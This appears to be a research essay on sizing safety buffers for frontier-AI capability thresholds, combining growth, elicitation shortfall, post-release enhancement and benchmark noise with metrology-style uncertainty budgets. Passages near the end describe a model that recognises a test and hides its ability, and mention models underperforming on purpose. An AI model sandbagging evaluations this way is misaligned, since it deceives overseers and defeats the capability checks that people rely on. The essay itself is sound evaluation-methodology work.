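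Scores can also saturate well below 100%, as the broken questions in SWE-bench Verified showed. ExploitGym is a set of 898 software vulnerabilities that models try to exploit, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. Several older cyber benchmarks were so close to saturation that Claude Mythos Preview appeared no better than GPT-5.5, but new, harder tests showed a large gap.

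### General progress and a particular threshold

Thresholds concern particular dangers, so even if the four allowances could be converted perfectly into general ability, the result would still have to be related to each danger. Anthropic lists separate thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats cyber thresholds as a separate domain.

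Models' abilities can differ widely between domains and improve at different speeds. In 2025 METR found that models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Horizons in competition maths doubled about every three months, while those in self-driving doubled about every 20. At those rates, six months of progress would be two doublings in competition maths and 0.3 in self-driving.

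Horizons were also shorter in cyber than in software. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a forum post that applied METR's method to hacking tasks, found that the best models of the time had a horizon of about six minutes, when o3's software horizon was around 110 minutes. The ranking of models also changed, with the smaller o4-mini beating o3. The six-minute figure is rough because the human times were estimated rather than measured.

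A general index can miss a narrow gain. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. If someone fine-tuned a model on virology, its ability to help make a weapon might rise sharply while its index score hardly moved. Better coding and maths could also raise the score without making the model more helpful to anyone in a laboratory.

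Epoch AI calculates separate index values for software, maths and cyber. It had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to produce the cyber version, because the general index contained almost none. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these separate values can't show long-term trends by field, since the method rescales them all to rise at the pace of the general index. The documentation describes no biology version, so a developer setting a biological threshold would have to build its own scale from tests that current models have not saturated.

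### Separate margins without a total

A developer could keep a separate margin for each domain instead of using a universal unit. This loses little, because nobody needs to add a cyber margin to a biological one. Within a domain, the developer could express all four allowances in the log-odds of success on a single hard test, which corrects for percentage points representing different amounts of capability at different scores.

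Checking each of the four allowances separately within a domain would be riskier. Suppose a model scores 45% on a test, the threshold corresponds to 65%, and the allowances are 8 points for growth, 6 for elicitation, 5 for enhancement and 8 for noise. Each fits within the 20 points available, but together they come to 27. A developer that never adds them up will pass a model that could exceed the threshold if several ordinary errors occurred at once.

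### The probability of crossing

Probability is another possible common unit. Instead of stating an allowance in doublings or points, the developer estimates the chance that the model is above the threshold, or will be before the next test. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If a threshold lay 10 months ahead of the trend, the model would most likely be below it, but there would be about a 20% chance that it had already crossed, assuming the upper half of the interval follows a normal distribution.

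Such figures are easy to compare across domains, and a developer can check them against the acceptable failure probability that structural engineers choose before setting their safety factors. But the developer still has to convert the allowances to a common unit. If a model is two doublings below a threshold, and growth and elicitation shortfall are each expected to be one doubling, give or take half a doubling, then either one alone has about a 2% chance of reaching the threshold. If the two are independent, their sum has a 50% chance of reaching it, which the developer can calculate only by adding them in the same unit.

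Working in probabilities lets the developer include its doubt about the conversion. If it has 1.5 doublings of time horizon left and plans a fourfold increase in effective compute, the calendar route predicts that the next model will cross the threshold, while the central estimates from the other two routes predict that it won't. A developer with no reason to prefer any route could give each a weight of one third and start from a one-in-three chance of crossing, then account for the scatter around each estimate. Using only the middle route would leave out that risk.

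Biology has no usable scale, but experts could estimate the probability directly, without a unit. Their estimates would be hard to calibrate because models cross a threshold once, so there is only one outcome to compare the estimates with.

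## Gains that fall under two allowances

Even when all four allowances are in the same unit, adding them gives the right total only if the developer counts each gain once. Suppose someone publishes a new scaffold a month after a model's release, and the model does much better with it. The gain looks like elicitation shortfall, because the evaluators failed to bring out something the model could do, but it also looks like post-release enhancement, because a released model has improved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this kind of event, in which a technique found after wide deployment reveals that the developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. A developer that counts this gain under both allowances reserves room for it twice.

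### Splitting the gain by date

Gains from methods that people had and could afford by the test date count as shortfall, and gains from later methods count as enhancement. Davidson and colleagues drew much the same line in 2023, when they recommended testing with the best enhancements available and keeping a safety buffer for future ones.

Suppose evaluators measure a time horizon of 4 hours. The best anyone could have got from the model that day was 6 hours, and six months later the best is 9 hours. The shortfall is 6/4, or 1.5x, and the enhancement is 9/6, also 1.5x. Multiplied together, they come to 2.25x, or 1.17 doublings.

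Suppose a researcher studies how much released models improve by comparing each model's launch score with its best score six months later. For this model, the researcher would report a post-release enhancement of 2.25x. A developer that multiplies this by the 1.5x shortfall from its own elicitation experiments gets 3.4x, and expects the model to reach 13.5 hours instead of 9. This estimate is 0.58 doublings too high because it counts the shortfall twice. If the threshold is 12 hours, the developer would impose stronger safeguards on a model that stays below it for the whole six months.

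The arithmetic works if both allowances use the same dividing line. Let *M* be the evaluators' score, and *B*(0) and *B*(*H*) the best possible scores at the start and end of the developer's exposure, as before:

$$\log_2\frac{B(H)}{M} = \log_2\frac{B(0)}{M} + \log_2\frac{B(H)}{B(0)}$$

The first term on the right is the shortfall and the second is the enhancement. *B*(0) cancels out, so the developer can misjudge it without changing the total. If the developer believed that 5 hours was the best possible on the test date, the shortfall would be 1.25x and the enhancement 1.8x, which still multiply to 2.25x. The total is wrong when the two figures come from studies that used different values of *B*(0). Combining a 1.25x shortfall from one team with a 1.5x enhancement from another would give about 1.9x, and the developer would expect 7.5 hours instead of 9.

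Since the line cancels out, a developer could skip it and keep one allowance of 2.25x. Goemans and colleagues describe an elicitation standard that would allow this, in which the developer asks what an actor with given resources could get from the model over a given period. Splitting is still useful because a developer can remove the shortfall now by testing better, but can only prepare for the enhancement.

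### Methods that are hard to date

Gains from some methods are hard to classify as either shortfall or enhancement. In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, METR (2024) treats elicitation as adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But it warns that the team may have missed a simple trick, which would count as shortfall, or that progress in the field may later make improvement much easier, which would count as enhancement.

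A gain can also be left out of both allowances. Suppose a scaffold uses only old techniques, but finding the right combination took months of trial and error. Evaluators who missed it still met METR's standard, because no other team could have found it quickly. If the enhancement allowance covers only new inventions, neither allowance includes the gain from the scaffold. To avoid this, the developer can list the methods it considers available on the test date and count the gain from anything else as enhancement. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that independent reviewers see the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs. These reviewers could also check the list.

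Whether a method was feasible also depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests setting the elicitation effort for each attacker skill level in advance. A test for a basic attacker might use only prompts that get around a model's refusals, while a test for an expert could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolds. In the example, an expert might have reached 6 hours on the test date and a novice only 4. If the expert's scaffold later becomes a free download, the rise from 4 hours to 6 is shortfall for the expert and enhancement for the novice. A developer that adds the expert's shortfall to the novice's enhancement counts the same 2 hours twice.

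Gains from ordinary software that a model uses as a tool can also fall under either allowance. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested two models on successive releases of the same applications, which programmers had not designed for AI agents. On QGIS, a mapping program, the success rate rose from 41% on the oldest release to 69% on the newest for a DeepSeek model, and from 33% to 65% for a Haiku model. Such a gain would be enhancement if the newest release came out after a capability test, and shortfall if evaluators had used an old release when a newer one was available.

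### New models come with new tools

Growth and enhancement also overlap, because evaluators tend to test a new model with better tools (scaffolds and prompts) than they used on the last one. A trend line through the scores rises because both the models and the tools improved. If a developer sets its growth allowance from that line and then adds an enhancement allowance for the same months, it counts the better tools twice.

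In its 2024 report on elicitation experiments, METR proposed a single safety margin to cover both improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation and improvements made by outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the weights. With separate allowances, the developer's improvements would count toward the growth allowance and the outsiders' toward the enhancement allowance, even if both used the same technique.

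Suppose the developer has a new model ready six months after the first test. The table shows the best time horizon each model could reach with the tools available on each date.

| | Tools from the first test date | Tools from six months later |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Next model | 12 hours | 18 hours |

A trend line through the best results goes from 6 hours to 18, a gain of 3x. The new model accounts for 2x and the new tools for 1.5x. If the developer multiplies the 3x by a separate 1.5x for enhancement, it counts the gain from tools twice and expects 27 hours instead of 18. But 27 hours would be a reasonable estimate of what the next model could do six months after its own release, if tools improved by another 1.5x. An allowance therefore needs a start date and an end date as well as a size.

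The developer can measure growth alone by testing both models with the same tools. AISI does something similar in cyber when it holds the token budget fixed. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on reusing neuroscience datasets, separately measures the effects of newer models, a prompt revised in response to the agents' failures, and a different scaffold. The newer models and the revised prompt each raised scores significantly. The different scaffold had no significant effect on Anthropic's Opus and made OpenAI's GPT model perform worse. A developer could count the gain from newer models as growth and the gain from the revised prompt as shortfall, since its evaluators could have read the failed runs and rewritten the prompt themselves.

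However, the measured growth may depend on which tools the developer holds fixed. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software upgrades, switching from the Terminus 2 scaffold to OpenHands raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 7.9 points and lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's by 4.3. The switch alone therefore changed the gap between the two models by about 12 points. The score of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, shifted by only 0.9 points.

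*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. Scores ranged from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the interval for the lower score stretched from almost zero to 0.58. The paper recommends testing models with several scaffolds, unless people will use the specific combination of model and scaffold being tested. For a growth allowance, the developer should do this with both the old model and the new one. Davidson and colleagues also note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, so the new model may gain more from new tools than the old one did.

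The overlap is probably small in METR's time-horizon series, since the companies' own scaffolds did not significantly beat METR's. It should be larger where evaluators started with weak tools. There is no standard share to subtract. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast enhancements improve over time but concluded that the data were insufficient. Until better data exist, a developer that estimates growth from scores achieved with the best available tools should not add a separate enhancement allowance for the same months.

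### Which allowances a decision needs

A developer rarely needs every allowance at once. METR's protocol lists four decisions that a test might inform: keeping a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and building an improved version, for example with four times the effective compute. For each decision, the developer adjusts the score for what could change if that decision goes ahead.

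Elicitation shortfall and benchmark noise apply to all four, because they are errors in the score itself. The other two allowances depend on the decision:

| Decision | Growth between assessments | Post-release enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a fixed model from the developer's own servers | None | Gains before the next retest and response |
| Publish a fixed model's weights | None | Gains for as long as people use copies |
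| Keep a fixed model inside the company | None | Gains that staff could make before the next retest, or a thief at any time |
| Continue training, or train a larger model | Gains until the next assessment | Gains that a thief could make with the new model's weights |

With a threshold of 12 hours, the developer could keep serving the first model, which would reach 9 hours in six months. The same test result would rule out training the next model without stronger safeguards, because that model would reach 18 hours. A developer that applied one buffer to both decisions would either restrict the first model unnecessarily or train the next one without enough protection.

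A model counts as fixed only if its weights stay the same. Developers sometimes train a model further and release the result under the same name, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. They need either a growth allowance that covers such updates or a new test for each one.

In 2024, METR thought the separate adjustments were unnecessary for weak models. It judged that if a model's horizon on its protocol was below one hour, none of the four decisions, including a further fourfold increase in effective compute, was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models passed one hour long ago, so their developers now have to make the adjustments.

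### Giving evaluators more than users have

A developer can cover shortfall and enhancement together by giving its evaluators an advantage over users. The evaluators might have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, extra fine-tuning on the dangerous task, or a much larger budget.

Suppose that, with such help, evaluators reach 8 hours on the test date, when an attacker could reach at most 6. No shortfall remains, and the score already includes part of the later enhancement. The developer needs an allowance only for the rise from 8 hours to 9, which is 1.13x instead of 1.5x. If it added the full 1.5x, it would expect 12 hours and count the rise from 6 to 8 twice. If the evaluators reached 10 hours, the developer would need no enhancement allowance for those six months.

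How much an advantage covers depends on what it is:

- Removing refusals adds no ability. It reveals what the model can already do, and attackers may get the same result with a clever prompt, so it reduces only the shortfall.
- Fine-tuning gives evaluators an advantage over people who can use a model only through an interface that doesn't allow it. Anyone who has the weights can do the same on the day of release, so for a model with public weights it again reduces only the shortfall.
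- A larger budget covers future price cuts. An evaluator who spends ten times an attacker's budget today learns roughly what that attacker could do once the price of running the model has fallen tenfold.

METR suggested a tenfold budget for tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success in many attempts may be enough. Advantages like this larger budget don't let evaluators test tools that nobody has written yet.

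*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls putting in more effort than an attacker would "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources, but doesn't specify how much effort is right. The objection is fair if the developer wants to know only what attackers can do today, but weaker if the extra work also replaces part of the enhancement allowance, particularly since fine-tuning is cheap.

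Few companies have committed to giving evaluators this kind of advantage. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues for testing versions specially trained on each dangerous task. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and found limited evidence that it had followed through. One reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it. Evaluators with an advantage can therefore shrink the enhancement allowance, but to judge by how much, a developer needs to compare what its evaluators got from past models at release with the best results anyone got from them later.

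### When each allowance relies on the other

Leaving a gain out of both allowances is more dangerous than counting it twice, which would only make the developer add safeguards too early. The elicitation team may leave out a promising scaffold because it expects the enhancement allowance to cover better scaffolds. The enhancement team may measure later gains from the best result possible on the test date because it expects the elicitation team to cover everything up to that result. In the example, neither team allows for the rise from 4 hours to 6. The developer multiplies 4 hours by 1.5 and expects 6, but the model reaches 9. If the threshold is 8 hours, the developer would pass a model that crosses it within six months.

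Published policies are ambiguous enough to allow this mistake. When Stelling and colleagues graded Google DeepMind's framework, they could say only that its "safety buffer" probably referred to enhancements after testing. But the framework also ties the buffer to the rate of progress, which suggests that it covers growth. Two teams could read the same policy and each conclude that the buffer covered the other team's problem.

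The developer can prevent both mistakes by writing the allowances as a chain, in which each one starts where the previous one ends. For the decision to train the next model, the example gives:

| Step | Starts at | Ends at | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 4 hours, the evaluators' score | 6 hours, the best possible that day | 1.5x |
| Growth between assessments | 6 hours | 12 hours, the next model with the same tools | 2x |
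| Better tools by the next assessment | 12 hours | 18 hours, the next model with the new tools | 1.5x |

The developer would count the same gain twice if one step ended at 6 hours and the next started at 4, and would leave a gain out if one step ended at 4 and the next started at 6. Benchmark noise makes the starting figure of 4 hours uncertain in both directions, so it is not a step in the chain.

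The whole chain has to use one decision, one attacker and one set of dates, and it has to account for how the developer defined the threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests conservative thresholds as a safeguard against poor elicitation, and Anthropic's first policy included cheap, known enhancements in its definition of ASL-3. If a threshold is already lower for these reasons, a developer that also subtracts a full allowance counts the same gain twice. If the developer later redefines the threshold without that provision, it has to add the lost margin back into the chain.

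## Combining the allowances when their errors are related

Allowances without overlaps or gaps combine to give the expected total, but any of them could be too small. If growth, elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement all exceed expectations in the same six months, a model can pass its threshold even though the allowances were right on average. The developer therefore needs extra margin, and how much depends on whether the errors tend to occur together.

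The standard laboratory method for combining errors comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which scientists usually call the GUM. JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international science and standards bodies. Its method has five steps:

1. Define the quantity and list every source of error.
2. Estimate each known bias and correct the result for it.
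3. Give each remaining error a standard uncertainty, which is its standard deviation.
4. Combine the standard uncertainties, allowing for errors that move together.
5. Multiply the combined figure by a coverage factor, which is larger the less risk one accepts.

The table that lists the sources and their sizes is the uncertainty budget.

In the third step, the standard deviation can come from repeated measurements or from judgement, and JCGM treats both alike in the calculation. It notes that a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and one from four by 42%. The scatter of 0.49 doublings in growth between successive models came from only four steps, so it is not much more reliable than a careful guess. Someone who knows only the limits of a shortfall can still estimate its standard deviation. If the shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere between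 zero and 1.2 doublings, its expected size is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.35.

The fourth step uses this formula, where *u*ᵢ is the standard uncertainty of source *i* and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in sources *i* and *j*:

$$u_c^2 = \sum_i u_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\,u_i\,u_j$$

The correlation is 0 if the two errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion. (The full formula also multiplies each uncertainty by the rate at which that source changes the total. If all four allowances are in doublings of the same scale, that rate is 1.)

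JCGM shows what happens when people ignore the second term. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and then connects them in series. All ten share the reference's error, so nothing cancels and the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Ignoring the second term treats the ten errors as independent, in which case most would cancel and the total would be uncertain by only 0.32 ohms.

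A companion document, JCGM (2012), covers how to decide from a measurement whether an item meets a limit. If the rules allow 10 nanograms of mercury in a litre of waste water, an inspector who accepts every sample that measures below 10 will be wrong about half the time when samples are close to the limit. The inspector can set a stricter acceptance limit, and the space between the two limits is called a guard band. With a standard uncertainty of 0.5 and a coverage factor of 1.645, the guard band is 0.8, so the inspector accepts only samples that measure 9.2 or less. Of the samples accepted at that level, at most one in twenty will really be over the limit. In a capability buffer, the threshold corresponds to the legal limit and the alarm score to the acceptance limit.

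### Why the expected sizes add up

Most laboratory errors can raise or lower a result, but growth, shortfall and enhancement nearly always put a model closer to the threshold than its score indicates. Developers seldom replace their strongest model with a weaker one, evaluators can't elicit more ability than a model has, and better tools don't make the best known result worse. Only noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

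Chemists have a similar problem with titration, in which they add a reagent until a signal shows that the reaction is complete. They always add slightly too much. JCGM tells them to estimate the average excess, correct for it, and treat only the spread around that average as uncertainty. For a buffer, this gives

$$w = \sum_i m_i + k\,u_c$$

where *w* is the width of the buffer, *m*ᵢ is the expected size of each source and *k* is the coverage factor. The expected sizes add in full, whatever the correlations. Only the spreads can partly cancel.

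Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This works for spreads around zero, but not for allowances that already include an expected increase, where it could make a developer's buffer far too small. In the budget that follows, it would give a buffer of 8.5x rather than the correct 20x, and the model would cross the threshold about one time in three instead of one in twenty.

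### An invented budget

The figures in this table are illustrative and are given in doublings of time horizon over six months. The expected growth assumes a doubling every four months, and the noise comes from METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The scatter in growth is a little below the measured 0.49 because part of the measured scatter was noise in the scores, which has its own row, and JCGM warns against counting the same error twice. The rows for shortfall and enhancement are guesses.

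| Source | Expected size | Standard deviation | Share of the combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between assessments | 1.5 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Elicitation shortfall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Post-release enhancement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 26% |
| Benchmark noise | 0 | 0.54 | 31% |

The expected sizes add up to 2.7 doublings. If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.54²), or 0.98 doublings. For a one-in-twenty risk, the developer multiplies this by 1.645 to get 1.6 doublings and adds the result to the 2.7. The buffer is then 4.3 doublings, or a factor of about 20.

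If the errors in growth, shortfall and enhancement always move together, their standard deviations add to 1.4 before the developer combines them with the noise. The uncertainty then rises to 1.5 and the buffer to 5.2 doublings, or about 36x. If the developer instead sizes each allowance separately for a one-in-twenty risk and adds the four results, the buffer is 5.9 doublings, or about 59x.

The decision also changes the total, because a released model that stays fixed needs no growth allowance, and a model still in training needs no enhancement allowance unless someone steals it.

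| Decision | Independent errors | Growth, shortfall and enhancement fully correlated | Each source's own 95% limit, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 20x | 36x | 59x |
| Released model, no growth | 6x | 8x | 13x |
| Model in training, no enhancement | 11x | 14x | 22x |

The 6x for a released model is in time horizon, while Anthropic's old buffer, which looks similar, was in effective compute. Converted to time horizon, the old buffer came to between 1.2 and 2.4 doublings, depending on the method. The released model in this example needs a buffer of 2.7 doublings.

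For a threshold of 160 hours, about a month of work, the alarm would go off at 8 hours with a 20x buffer, 4.4 hours with 36x and 2.7 hours with 59x. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have set off the alarm with any of these buffers.

Adding the separate limits is cautious but not sensible, because it assumes that four errors all reach their one-in-twenty limits at once. If the errors are independent, a model would exceed the resulting 59x buffer only about once in 1,900 cases. Even if the three main errors are fully correlated, it would do so only about once in 60. JCGM objects to combining "safe" limits because the result no longer corresponds to any known level of risk. It recommends estimating each source of error realistically and applying a single factor at the end, which anyone can undo or change.

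The budget also shows how much the buffer would shrink with better estimates. Noise is the largest source of spread, but halving it would only cut the buffer from 20x to 17x. Halving both the expected shortfall and its spread would cut the buffer to 14x, because the shortfall adds to the sum of expected sizes as well as to the spread.

The calculation assumes normal distributions, which can't be right for every source. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would make the shortfall negative about 12% of the time, but a shortfall can't be negative. If shortfall and enhancement instead follow skewed distributions that stay above zero, with the same means and standard deviations, the 20x buffer becomes about 21x. A developer can calculate this by drawing many random values from each distribution and adding them up. JCGM (2023), an overview of the guides, lists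 a supplement on propagating whole distributions.

The shape of the distribution matters more for smaller risks. For a one-in-a-hundred risk, the independent budget gives about 31x. But JCGM cautions that limits at 99% and above are especially hard to justify, because people usually know very little about the extremes of a distribution. A developer that wants to limit the chance of crossing a threshold to one in a thousand can calculate a buffer, but would have little evidence that the buffer achieves that limit.

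### Why the errors might rise together

With a 20x buffer, the risk of crossing the threshold is one in twenty if the errors are independent and about one in seven if the three main errors are fully correlated. The developer therefore needs to know whether one cause could make all three errors larger than expected.

Reasoning training is a plausible shared cause of errors in the allowances. It makes the next model stronger, which adds to growth. It also helps the model make better use of long attempts, so evaluators who keep their old token budget miss more of its ability. As the model gets cheaper to run after release, attackers can afford longer attempts.

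AISI's cyber tests give some support for this. The trend is about 60% steeper at the larger token cap, so an evaluator who kept the smaller cap would fall another 0.8 doublings behind every six months.

AI-assisted research could have the same effect. If AI systems speed up developers' work, new models arrive sooner. The same systems can write scaffolds for models already released, so those models improve faster too.

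Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements only start to work once a model is big enough, so larger models may also gain more from them. An unexpectedly strong model could then also be unexpectedly good at using new tools. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate the size of this effect.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o with four scaffolds on a customer-service benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's success rate by up to 27 percentage points. A scaffold with worked examples tripled the gap between Sonnet and the smaller Haiku. However, each combination had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the gap could have grown from just one task to three.

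Shortfall and enhancement can share a cause even when the model stays the same. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed scaffolds with the same model on a set of coding issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved with every scaffold. A developer that tested with only the best scaffold would miss 37 issues that an attacker could solve by trying all five and checking the answers. The gap also suggests that a later scaffold could combine the strengths of the existing ones. If different scaffolds solve very different problems with the same model, that model may have both a large shortfall and a large enhancement to come. Some of the 37 are probably due to luck, though, because five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more issues than the best single attempt.

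### Why they might not

Several results, however, suggest that the choice of scaffold adds little, particularly for models that evaluators already test well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared scaffolds on two models and found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. All but the largest of these differences could have been chance. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the companies' own scaffolds did not beat METR's defaults. If the choice of scaffold adds so little, unexpected growth in capability can't come with a large unexpected gain from scaffolds.

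In the same coding comparison, some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens as others for each problem solved. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with a more efficient scaffold, even at the same pass rate per attempt. Comparing pass rates alone would miss this route to a higher score.

Strong models might also need scaffolds less. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that a capable enough model can work out useful procedures for itself, leaving little for a developer's scaffold to add. Growth and enhancement would then move in opposite directions, and a model that was better than expected would gain less than expected from new tools. The paper cites an earlier study on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in which better models and more reasoning effort often helped more than changes to the agent did. But it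 also reports that one small change, which let the agent stop and report, raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 and a set of mazes, though its effects on computer tasks were small and mixed. Strong models can still benefit from such changes, at least on some tasks.

Starace's experiment fits neither pattern well, because using several agents helped on the harder questions only within the Anthropic family. Starace concluded that model family mattered more than capability, so a developer would have reason to estimate the relationship from its own models.

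The errors in the shortfall and enhancement allowances can also run in opposite directions, since misjudging the best result possible on the test date makes one allowance too large and the other too small. Better elicitation has a similar effect, because a team that finds a better scaffold before release raises the measured score and leaves outsiders less to discover afterwards. If the two errors had a correlation of −0.5 and the others were unrelated, the buffer in the example would fall from 20x to 17x.

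### What the existing data can test

The sizes of two gains can be strongly related even if the errors in estimating them are not correlated. If a developer knows that larger models gain more from scaffolds, it can set a larger enhancement allowance for a larger model, and the remaining errors may be unrelated. JCGM likewise attributes correlation to the random variables that describe what people know about physical quantities, not to the quantities themselves. Similarly, once evaluators know from AISI's finding about tokens that the shortfall under a fixed cap grows with each model, they should raise the cap or the expected shortfall and stop treating the growth as unexpected.

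None of these scaffold studies tracks a developer's errors in forecasting growth, shortfall and enhancement across the same series of models. They compare scaffolds at a single point in time, so they can show whether gains differ between models, but not whether the forecast errors occur together.

The causes may also be hard to separate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studied agents that reproduce scientific results, found that the scaffold changed both how a model worked and how well it performed. Claude Opus 4.5 looked at images directly in 3% of cases with Claude Code and 62% with another scaffold. GPT-5.4 went from 1% to 56% in a similar comparison. The paper concludes that the effects of models and scaffolds are "not cleanly separable". If that is right, the correlation between growth and enhancement depends on which combinations the evaluators tested.

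*Agent Evaluation Reliability* also estimated how much each cause contributes to the variation in leaderboard results. Lasting differences between models accounted for less than the combined effect of scaffolds, a model's match with the benchmark, and its match with particular tasks. This suggests that many errors are local and would partly cancel across a broad set of benchmarks. But a threshold for hacking or biology covers one domain, so a local error there may have nothing to cancel it. The paper adds that its result depends on which models it included, since current frontier models are similar and an older, more varied group could look different.

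The evidence does not justify assuming either independence or full correlation. The route through larger inference budgets has the best support because AISI measured it directly, while the evidence on scaffolds is mixed. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of the three main errors would give a buffer of about 28x, but that figure is a guess at the middle of the range.

### Giving a shared cause its own row

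When two errors have a known shared cause, JCGM offers a better solution than guessing their correlation. If a laboratory uses the same thermometer for two measurements, the thermometer's error affects both. The laboratory can list the thermometer's calibration as a separate source of error, and the remaining errors in the two measurements are then independent.

A developer could do the same with inference spending. Suppose half the variance in growth, shortfall and enhancement comes from uncertainty about how well models will use larger budgets, which gives the correlation of 0.5. The developer then tests its models at the larger budget and finds the gains it expected. Removing this uncertainty reduces the buffer from 28x to 16x. If the gains are larger than expected, the developer has to raise all three allowances, but it learns this before the decision.

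The exchange rate between units is another shared source of error. If a developer uses the same rate to convert growth and enhancement from effective compute into time horizon, an error in the rate changes both, just as an error in the reference resistor did. In the example, growth and enhancement total 2.1 doublings of time horizon. If the rate is 0.62 doublings of time horizon per doubling of compute, with an uncertainty of 0.2, it adds an uncertainty of 0.68 doublings to that total. Treating the two conversions as independent would give 0.52.

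Rare breakthroughs are harder to represent. Suppose the errors are independent in ordinary periods, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a new training method that adds half a doubling to each of growth, shortfall and enhancement. The correlation between any two of them would be only about 0.1, which a developer could easily dismiss, yet the chance of exceeding the 20x buffer would rise from 5% to 9%. Listing the breakthrough as a separate event with its own probability makes the added risk visible, and the developer can update that entry when its researchers learn about a new method.

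### Without a reference standard

The method works best when the right answer is already known for a similar object, as when a laboratory checks its scales against a reference weight. JCGM explains that most such comparisons work because the unknown object and the standard respond to their surroundings in much the same way. Nobody has a reference model whose ability to help make a weapon is known independently. Password-locked models come closest, but a model that underperforms for reasons of its own would probably respond differently to the same elicitation.

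JCGM restricts the guard-band method to items with a single measurable property that has "an essentially unique true value". The length of a steel bar fails this test if nobody states the temperature, because the bar expands as it warms. For a model, the equivalent conditions are the attacker, the budget, the tools and the date. A developer that leaves any of them out adds an uncertainty that doesn't appear in the table.

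According to JCGM, the uncertainty of the method itself may be the hardest part to estimate, because other methods, some of them still unknown, might give different but equally valid results. Elicitation shortfall fits this description almost exactly. JCGM suggests measuring the same thing in several ways and exchanging standards between laboratories, which for AI would mean having independent teams test the same model. JCGM does not count plain mistakes as uncertainty, so an uncertainty budget would not have covered the error in METR's curve-fitting software.

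A model that recognises a test might hide some of its ability. Nobody can size an allowance for this, and the hiding would also make the evidence behind the other allowances look reassuring, with little noise, a flat elicitation curve and small gains from new tools. To the developer, these results would look like independent evidence that the model was safe, even though they all had the same hidden cause.

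If a model showed only a quarter of its true time horizon in every test, it would be two doublings closer to the threshold than its score indicated. With the 20x buffer and independent errors, its chance of crossing the threshold would be about two in three, while the budgeted chance would still be one in twenty.

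## Whether enough data exist to calibrate the allowances

In the budget behind the 20x buffer, the figures for elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement were guesses, and the figure for the scatter in growth came from four pairs of models. To base the allowances on measurements, a developer needs a record of past cases for each one. The public records are short, and most of them describe coding.

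### Counting the cases

What counts as a case depends on the allowance. For noise, it is a family of related test tasks. For growth, it is a forecast that can be compared with the next model's score. For shortfall, it is a model tested with both ordinary and better elicitation at about the same date. For enhancement, it is a released model retested later with newer tools. The table gives a rough count from the main public studies, and a longer search would add to it.

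| Allowance | Public cases | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark noise | 79 task families for each model on METR's suite, and hundreds of cyber tasks | Software, research and cyber |
| Growth between assessments | 4 steps between successive models from one company, or up to 13 if steps between companies count | Software, with a shorter series in cyber |
| Elicitation shortfall | 21 models in three studies, some perhaps counted twice | 10 on hacking tasks, the rest on general, software, maths and clinical tasks |
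| Post-release enhancement | 8 retests that come close to the ideal | Software and general computer tasks |

The noise allowance clearly has the most data. The growth allowance comes second for estimating the average rate, because METR's series of time horizons is long and consistent. But METR's first sign that growth had sped up in 2024 rested on only six models, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Calibrating the error term in a growth allowance requires past forecast errors, and there are fewer of those than measured shortfalls, although each measured shortfall is only a lower limit.

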